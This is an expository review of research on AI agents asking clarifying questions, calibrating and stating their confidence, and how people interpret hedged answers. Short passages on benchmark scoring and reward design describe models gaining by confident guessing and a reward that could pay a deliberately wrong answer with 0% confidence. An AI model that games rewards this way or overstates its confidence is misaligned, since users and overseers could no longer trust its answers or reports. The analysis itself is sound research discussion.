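Learning more about a user's goal doesn't always improve an agent's work, which is why information gain differs from the value of information. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) measures the effect on the task directly. From a given point in a conversation, it runs the agent several times with the same hidden user goal. In two runs the agent continues as it likes, and in up to three others it first gets the answer to a chosen question. The value of that question is the difference in average score between the two sets of runs.

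In the sales example, the right report scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and an agent that doesn't ask guesses "calendar". If the manager means calendar quarters, the agent scores 1 with or without the question, so asking adds 0. If the manager means fiscal quarters, asking raises the score from 0 to 1. Since 70% of managers mean calendar quarters and 30% mean fiscal quarters, asking adds an average of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. This calculation credits a question only for its improvement over guessing, which ordinary task rewards don't measure separately.

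CLEAT measures the value of a question by what the agent actually does with the answer, whereas the textbook value of information assumes that the agent makes the best use of it. An agent that ignores the word "fiscal" in an answer gains nothing from it, and one that learns to find the firm's calendar no longer needs to ask. Since the value of a question changes during training, a small network called the controller learns to predict it from fresh runs each round. When the agent is in use, the controller chooses the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero.

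Huang and colleagues compared CLEAT with 13 alternatives, all built on Qwen3-4B, including their version of the information-gain method. The table shows results for six of the ten settings, in percent.

| Test | Original model | Task reward only | Information gain | Best alternative | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Judging whether a request is incomplete (IN3) | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
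| Questions with missing information (AskMind) | 38.7 | 39.7 | 42.9 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| Airline service | 23.8 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Retail service | 20.9 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Telecom service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 24.9 |

CLEAT had the highest average on every test, but only its gains on travel planning and IN3 are large. Several other gains, including those on telecom and AskMind, are no bigger than the variation between three training runs. Training on the task reward alone barely improved the model's judgment of incomplete requests, which fits the idea that models don't learn when to ask from such rewards.

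During training, CLEAT's controller picks which questions to try. When Huang and colleagues picked them by information gain instead, the success rate fell from 35.0% to 23.3% on airline tasks and from 24.9% to 20.8% on telecom tasks. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the work. On retail tasks the difference was less than one percentage point, so information gain is sometimes a good enough way to choose questions.

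CLEAT hasn't eliminated lucky guesses. On AskMind, it answered 48.4% of questions correctly but recovered all the missing information in only 34.9%, so it answered at least 13.5% correctly without having all that information.

### Judgment or a habit of asking

All of these methods make models ask more questions, or better ones, in tests full of incomplete requests. A model should also carry out complete requests without asking unnecessary questions, but much of the evidence doesn't test this. Every report in CLARITI's main test was incomplete, as was every task in the HiL-Bench training experiment. In one case, GPT-5 produced only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none, but that report was also incomplete.

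CIGAsk's results on clear requests are mixed. If the test has the same 16% share of ambiguous requests as PACIFIC as a whole, then out of 100 requests the model asks about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so around 60% of its questions are unnecessary. It is more than three times as likely to ask about an ambiguous request as a clear one, but a manager would notice the extra questions. The same training worked much better on a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

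CLEAT's score of 84.0% on IN3 counts both asking about vague instructions and proceeding with complete ones. This makes it better evidence than a score from a test with no complete instructions. However, a model that always asks can still score well if most of the instructions are vague, so the error rate on complete instructions matters more than the combined score.

Results in unfamiliar domains are also uneven. The information-gain model trained only on shopping tasks, but it raised average success on airline tasks from 24.5% to 29.9%, which is between two and three more successes per agent across 50 tasks. CLEAT improved on two games it hadn't trained on, though they came from the same collection as two of its training environments.

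Li and colleagues say that CIGAsk transfers across datasets, but for two of their three main datasets this means that they trained a new model with the same settings. They also tested the model trained on PACIFIC, which covers financial tables, on two unfamiliar sets of general-knowledge questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions, and they present these low rates as restraint. The 9.4% rate was on NQ Open, which comes from Natural Questions, where Min and colleagues found ambiguities in more than half of the test questions. If the questions the model saw are typical of that source, it probably missed most of the ambiguous ones, and only some of its skill at deciding when to ask carried over.

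### What happens with people

The best test with real users comes from Pranav M R and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B to ask about pictures. They hid details from long image descriptions and rewarded the model for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised the share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the model couldn't ask anything, training made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the questions, not better guesses.

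A preregistered study then tested the trained model with 76 people over 456 sessions. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained model, people got images that matched the photograph better, answered fewer questions, and spent less time. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated users what to ask real ones.

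The study didn't test how well the model chooses when to ask, because it asked a question at every turn until the person stopped it. In simulations where the trained models could decide when to stop asking, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. The participants could also find the answers in the photograph, while a manager who hasn't decided how to treat returned goods has no answer to look up.

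CIGAsk, CLEAT and the information-gain method used language models to simulate the user in both training and testing. CLARITI used a simulated user, GPT-5, only in testing. In its training, a language model scored the questions, but nobody answered them. Training with an unreliable simulated user may make a model ask less often. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller simulated user, which gave a reply consistent with the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The model trained with it asked clarifying questions on 46.2% of ambiguous requests instead of 87.3%, and its answers got worse. Real users are surely more reliable than that, but in the planning sessions in *From Questions to Decisions*, they often left out the fact an agent needed. A model trained on such replies might learn not to ask good questions, because they would often go unrewarded.

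These four projects therefore can't show whether people would find the new questions worth answering. A trial in people's own work could, if it included many complete requests.

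## Measuring and training an agent's confidence

Every rule for asking questions starts from a probability, so an overconfident agent can follow the right rule and still ask too rarely. In the sales example, an agent that is 70% sure of the quarter should ask only if a question is less than 30% as burdensome as a correction. If its real chance of guessing right is 50%, the limit should be 50%, and the agent will wrongly skip questions that are between 30% and 50% as burdensome as a correction.

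### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

An agent is calibrated if the answers it calls 70% likely turn out to be right 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, on which a perfect score is zero. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bands by stated confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

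An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that is right 30% of the time and always states 30% is therefore perfectly calibrated, despite its low accuracy. Calibration also differs from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, which researchers measure with AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random ranking.

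Suppose two agents each prepare ten reports and get seven right. The first states 70% confidence for every report. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so a manager can't tell from the percentages which three reports are wrong. The second states 95% for the right reports and 85% for the wrong ones. Its calibration error is 0.29, but its AUROC is 1, so a manager who learns to distrust "85%" will catch every mistake. Rescaling can correct the second agent's percentages, but it can't separate the first agent's right reports from its wrong ones, because they all have the same percentage.

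### The Brier score

The Brier score for one stated confidence q is the penalty (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Take answers that are right 70% of the time. An agent that claims 0.9 has an expected penalty of

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

An agent that claims 0.7 has an expected penalty of

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

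In general, if the true probability is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The agent's claim, q, affects only the second term, which is zero only when q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking penalties don't have it. If the penalty is the plain distance between q and a, its expected value in this example, where p = 0.7, is 0.7 − 0.4q. The agent then expects a lower penalty for claiming certainty (0.30) than for honestly reporting 0.7 (0.42).

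The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, so a poor score may not show which of the two is weak. The two agents with ten reports each have nearly the same average penalty, 0.21 and 0.22.

### Where a confidence estimate comes from

A language model computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. Obtaining these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but most commercial services don't reveal them. They measure how likely the wording was, not whether the answer is true. A model that reasons before it answers has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes one, so the tokens in its final answer look nearly certain.

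A developer can also estimate confidence by running the model several times and counting how often it reaches the same answer. This multiplies the computation by the number of runs, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, such as always assuming that fiscal years start in January. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared ten measures based on eight runs with the confidence that a model stated at the end of a single run. The stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of six comparisons. Both exceptions were on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

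A model's own statement of its confidence requires only an extra line of output and works with any model that can follow instructions. Its usual fault is overconfidence, as Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) note in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, and how people interpret the wording is another problem. Early results were encouraging, though they came from older models. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

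Finally, a developer can train a separate predictor on past answers marked right or wrong. The predictor can be a second language model or a "probe", a simple formula applied to the first model's internal activity. A probe takes much less compute to run.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several of these sources in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining passages of text, and removed some of the necessary passages so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six unfamiliar sets of questions.

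| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own statement, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Own statement, after training on right answers only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate language model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
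| Own statement, after training with a Brier term | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Token probabilities were the best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on HotpotQA, but they were very poorly calibrated there. Both separate predictors did well on familiar questions and much worse on unfamiliar ones. The model in the second row had the most worrying result. It answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and its AUROC of 0.50 and calibration error of 0.37 are exactly what it would have scored by claiming 100% confidence every time.

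### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, attribute this kind of overconfidence to the way developers score models. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" can never score higher than a guess, however unlikely the guess is to be right. A request for clarification also earns 0.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. One model answers 60 correctly and abstains on the other 40, so it scores 60. Another gives the same 60 correct answers and guesses the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time. This model would rank higher, with an average score of 70, although it would also give an average of 30 false answers.

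Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench for software repair and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. The researchers argue that adding special tests for false answers won't help much while the main rankings reward guessing.

They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). "I don't know" still scores 0. For a model whose answer is right with probability p, answering is worth

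p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, the guessing model above scores 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, and the candid one still scores 60.

The formula also gives the threshold when the harm is known. In the version of the sales example where the report goes straight to the board, a right report is worth 10 and a wrong one −50. The penalty is five times the reward, so t = 5/6. An agent that is only 70% sure should ask if it can, and otherwise send nothing. Kalai and colleagues don't expect tests to match real harms this way, because harms differ between uses. They only want tests to state the threshold, so that one model can do well at any threshold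 by answering when its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise.

The arithmetic proves that guessing raises the expected score on such tests, but not that the tests cause models to guess, and the paper doesn't test this experimentally. The results in the table are closer to direct evidence. Training on right answers alone raised the calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.40 to 0.46. The error fell on HotpotQA itself, but only because accuracy rose from 40% to 63% while the model's stated confidence stayed near 100%.

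A model may also fail to apply a threshold it is given. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B abstained more as its confidence fell or the instructed threshold rose, but its confidence had only about two thirds as much weight in its decisions as the threshold. With no instructed threshold, it tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%.

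### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training reward instead of the test. Their method, RLCR, has the model write an answer and a confidence q, then gives it

a − (q − a)²,

which is 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. If the answer is right with probability p and the model states p honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

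Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one, another proper scoring rule, can bring this problem back even when correct answers are rewarded. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, honestly reporting 50% confidence then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the point for being right, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

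The method worked well on familiar material. On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the reward, because telling the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

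The model's stated confidence is still unreliable on unfamiliar questions, which a deployed agent meets all the time. An error of 0.21 means that the confidence was typically off by about 21 percentage points. When the model gave several different answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidences in them could add up to more than 100%.

A simpler option is to reward "I don't know" directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This teaches a model when to abstain at one level of risk. A calibrated confidence score is more flexible because the user can set different thresholds for a draft and a board report.

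### Confidence over many steps

Small error rates compound over the many steps of an agent's task. If a task has 50 steps, each succeeds with probability 0.99, and any failure ruins the task, the agent succeeds 61% of the time. At 0.98 per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. So an agent that believes it is 99% reliable per step when it is 98% reliable overestimates its chance of finishing by about 24 percentage points. Real steps aren't independent, since agents repair some mistakes and make others worse, but *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) also describes a sharp decline in performance as tasks get longer.

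One way to estimate an agent's chance of success is to ask for its confidence at each step and multiply the results. Matsnev tested a version of this, the geometric mean, on household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, where it mostly detected the length of an attempt, because failed attempts take longer than successful ones. The formula predicted success with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96, but the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.94 when he replaced the confidences with random numbers.

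Asking for one estimate of the whole task avoids this problem, but agents are bad at making one. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models could predict which factual questions they would answer correctly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction on 100 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of the same model, which could read files but not run tests, estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. The table gives average estimates in percent.

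| Model | Actual success | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

Confidence fell during the work, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop did little to identify failures. It also left Claude underconfident at the 75% point, although the paper states that all its results show overconfidence. Seeing the finished code didn't help either. AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 before work began and 0.51 to 0.58 after it was finished, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the code depended on a setting it couldn't look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a solution that looked plausible but was wrong.

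Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at roughly twice the price. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a standard statistical rescaling brought the error down to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change how the estimates rank, and with an AUROC of 0.58, most of the rescaled estimates must be close to 35%. They would be well calibrated but nearly useless for choosing which code to check. For Claude and Gemini, the search for bugs lowered confidence more on failures than on successes, which helps tell them apart, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

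Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. Some models lowered their estimates of success after seeing their own failures in the context, but others did not. The models made roughly sensible decisions about whether to attempt a task, given their inflated estimates, so better estimates should lead to better decisions.

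Li, Yu and colleagues tracked the confidence of five open models during long research tasks, in which the models searched the web for obscure facts or answered expert questions. Halfway through, the models' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. No confidence measure they tried had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point. At the end, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85, but the models were still far too confident on average.

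The proposed explanation is that agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, 87% of attempts included at least one change of approach, and the average was 8.5 changes. A model might be 70% confident in a line of search that it drops two steps later, so that confidence has little to do with its eventual answer. Confidence tracked success better after the last change of direction than before it. But by then the agent is also nearer the end and has seen more evidence, so the comparison can't show whether the improvement came from settling on one approach or from having more evidence.

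Programming tasks gave a better early signal. On TerminalBench, where the agents worked through a command line, the halfway AUROC for three of the models was between 0.66 and 0.78. Commands there change files, so an early mistake tends to stay, and agents changed direction less often. These scores are higher than those Kaddour and colleagues found for programming, but their study used different models and tasks and had a separate copy of the model judge.

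For research work, it is better to check an agent's confidence after it finishes. Restarting when the final confidence was low gave more accurate answers than interrupting the agent to reflect whenever its confidence dipped, and took about the same number of steps. A manager can use this method for a report that nobody has sent yet, but restarting can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as emailing customers.

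### Training an agent to foresee failure

The Brier reward also works for whole tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B state at every step how likely it was to complete its ALFWorld task. During training, the model attempted each task six times. When an attempt ended, each of its steps received up to 1 − (c − Y)², where c was the confidence at that step and Y was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward also included smaller terms for format and for keeping confidences spread out.

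The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in four versions of the training, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from the agent learning how often it fails in general. The agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but failed attempts were so much longer that only 5.7% of all steps came from successful ones. An agent that gave its confidence as 5.7% at every step would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better). The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

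Some of the improvement came from the agent getting better at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Among the first three steps of each attempt, 56–66% of the most confident tenth came from successful attempts, up from 49% before training. But the agent had mainly learned which tasks were hard for it. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC had not clearly improved. In a second text game, TextWorld, this same-task AUROC rose slightly in the first few steps.

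Such an agent could tell a manager at the start that it usually fails at this sort of job, which is a good reason to give the job to a person. But once it had started, it couldn't reliably warn the manager that a particular attempt was going wrong.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

Matsnev's method replaces the single confidence score with two scores, one for the action and one for the request. The request score is 0 when the request has one correct reading, 0.5 when the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 when critical details are missing. The agent has to ask a clarifying question when the request score is 0.5 or higher.

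He removed details from half of the tasks in ALFWorld and in WebShop, an online shopping simulation, and compared his method with a prompt that elicits a single confidence score. Both prompts let the agent ask questions. The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall as in HiL-Bench, but here it measures whether the agent asked on the incomplete tasks and not on the complete ones.

| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two numbers | Household, one score | Household, two numbers |
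|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The separate number helped in nine of ten cases, often by a lot. But half of the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. On the shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7 beat that F1. The household results are more convincing than they look, because the agents chose correctly whether to ask in 62–76% of tasks, compared with 50% for an agent that always asked.

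Asking at better moments didn't reliably improve the agents' results. GLM-4.7 completed more shopping tasks with the two numbers (19% instead of 11%), but DeepSeek's success rate on household tasks dropped from 54% to 23%. In failed attempts, Matsnev saw agents spend much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action. The numbers are also not calibrated. When he raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household requests that GPT-5.1 noticed fell from 48% to 4%.

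Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to separate the two kinds of doubt instead of relying on prompts. He points to SAGE-Agent, a project by Suri and colleagues that used reinforcement learning with a reward weighted by certainty. This training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy in deciding whether to ask for clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%.

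## How people read an AI's expressions of uncertainty

If the sales agent says its report is "probably right", the manager has to judge how likely that means, and people interpret such words differently. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) showed this for climate science in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In samples from 24 countries, laypeople tended to read such phrases as closer to 50% than the scientists meant. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought their readings closer to the intended meaning.

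An expression of uncertainty is intelligible if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's own uncertainty, and if the listener forms the right belief from it and acts on that belief.

A calibrated agent that passes the test of faithfulness can still mislead the manager. Suppose it writes "probably" only on reports that have a 70% chance of being right. As before, a right report is worth 10 and a wrong one that reaches the board is worth −50, so the manager should send a report only if it is more than 83% likely to be right. A manager who takes "probably" to mean 95% will send these reports, expecting an average value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. The actual average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, while holding a report back is worth 0.

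Faithful words can also mislead when the model's estimate is wrong. If the agent estimates a 95% chance when the real chance is 70%, "almost certainly" faithfully reports its estimate, but the manager loses the same amount.

### Words, numbers and ranges

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an AI's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a simulated trivia task by varying the phrase that introduced each answer.

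| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, "pretty sure" persuaded about half of people and "quite sure" nearly all of them, a larger difference than most writers would expect.

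Numbers are more precise than words, but people don't always understand them. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao et al., 2024) reviews earlier research in which people often preferred words and found them more intuitive, while even experts misread numbers and error bars. In one of the studies it cites, however, Bansal and colleagues found that people classified sentiment and answered questions better when they were shown a system's numerical confidence.

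An agent can give a range for a quantity, such as next quarter's revenue, and a short list of candidates for other kinds of answer. Moghaddam and Alipour cite evidence that such lists improve people's decisions when they come from conformal prediction, a method that makes the lists contain the right answer at a chosen rate. For most office messages, the climate result suggests writing the word and the number together, as in "probably (about 70%)".

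### What people believe after reading an answer

A model's explanations may not convey its internal confidence, even when that confidence is informative. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

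In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own probabilities were better (AUROC 0.75 to 0.78). On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People's confidence followed the wording, as it should. It also rose with length, even though longer explanations didn't help them spot wrong answers (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A page of justification attached to a doubtful sales report could therefore make the manager trust the report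 more without helping them spot its errors.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers selected these responses from existing data and did not test a system that matches its wording to its confidence.

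But people's own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and they had nobody to ask.

### First-person hedges and reliance

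Kim and colleagues studied how people respond when an AI hedges. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of those groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

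| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who never saw the AI's answers were the most accurate, probably because nearly all of them searched the internet.

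The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. The gain came from making people more careful with a system that was wrong half the time. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If these differences held elsewhere, random hedges would lower people's overall accuracy once a system was right more than about 74% of the time. An accurate agent has to hedge mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

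### Whether hedging backfires

One objection is that users prefer confident answers and will abandon a system that hedges. The same experiment provides some support for this. On a five-point scale, people's willingness to use the system was 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.25 without hedges. One participant called the system "very non-committal". First-person hedges improved people's accuracy the most but also made them least willing to use the system, which is a problem for any developer who trains on user approval.

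But people don't seem to dislike every expression of doubt. Willingness was 3.36 with impersonal hedges. Kim and colleagues also cite Radensky and colleagues' study of a music recommender, in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most. Perhaps people object mainly to hedges that don't help them, such as the random ones in the medical experiment.

The other common objection is that people will learn to ignore constant hedging. They would be right to ignore a hedge on every answer, because it wouldn't help them tell good answers from bad ones. In the experiments so far, though, people have reacted too strongly to hedges. They almost never relied on a trivia answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", even though some such answers might be right.

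A manager who reads the same warning every week could plausibly stop noticing it, and these experiments were too short to rule that out. Only 11 of the 50 works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review of human-AI collaboration observed more than a single episode of use.

### Whether hedges match the model's uncertainty

Hedges can help people choose what to check only if they reflect the model's uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this for 16 models on ten sets of questions. They split each response into separate claims and compared two numbers for each claim. The first, dec, is how decisive the wording sounds, as judged by another language model. The second, conf, is the share of 20 further responses from the same model that support the claim. For a response with N claims, the score is

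F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec − conf|.

Suppose the sales agent flatly states that the manager means calendar quarters (dec = 1), but only 14 of 20 further responses agree (conf = 0.7). The score for this claim is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

The overall score weights every level of confidence equally, so a model that always sounded certain would get 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often sounded certain even when their answers varied widely. With the best of several simple instructions for each test, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. These scores are still poor, because a model that sounded exactly half sure of everything would score 0.75. That is also a weakness of the measure, since such a model would not help a manager decide what to check.

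Better estimates of accuracy don't automatically produce better wording. One method has the model list facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence. It lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. Temperature scaling, a standard statistical correction, raised the score in only 8 of 16 comparisons.

Liu and colleagues' solution needs no training. A language model writes instructions for another model to reflect on its confidence and express it in words. These instructions improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons. This preference doesn't show whether people formed the right beliefs or made better decisions.

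The measurement also depends on how well a language model judges how wording sounds to people. The model's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.67. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a way to collect human ratings directly. A language model writes 50 versions of the same answer, ranging from high confidence to a refusal to answer, and people annotate them. The models in the *MetaFaith* study are also old now, and newer ones may hedge more faithfully.

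### Training on the reader's forecast

A developer can instead reward a model based on what its readers come to believe. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts after reading the model's text, whatever its wording.

They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages:

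1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model merged them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs itself.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The main part of the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

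In the sales example, the agent's reward depends on how the reader interprets its words. The manager means calendar quarters with probability 0.7. If the agent's words lead the reader to give that meaning a probability of 0.7, the expected reward is 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.61. If they lead the reader to give it 0.95, the expected reward falls to −0.93. An agent whose readers take "probably" to mean 95% would therefore learn to use a different word, or a number. Damani and colleagues examined a scheme in which the logarithm could reward deliberately wrong answers. That doesn't happen here, because the reward depends only on the probability the reader gives to the right answer.

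Band and colleagues compared this model with one trained only to be factual. Readers' forecasts were much better calibrated with this model and at least as accurate, whether the readers were people or language models. With language models as readers, the improvement extended to science and biomedical questions that were not in the training data. The model also wrote better-calibrated biographies, a task it wasn't trained on.

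The human readers had instructions to ignore what they already knew, but a manager would use that knowledge. The hedges can still mislead people. In one biography, the model gave Ireland and Scotland as possible birthplaces for the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, who is South African.

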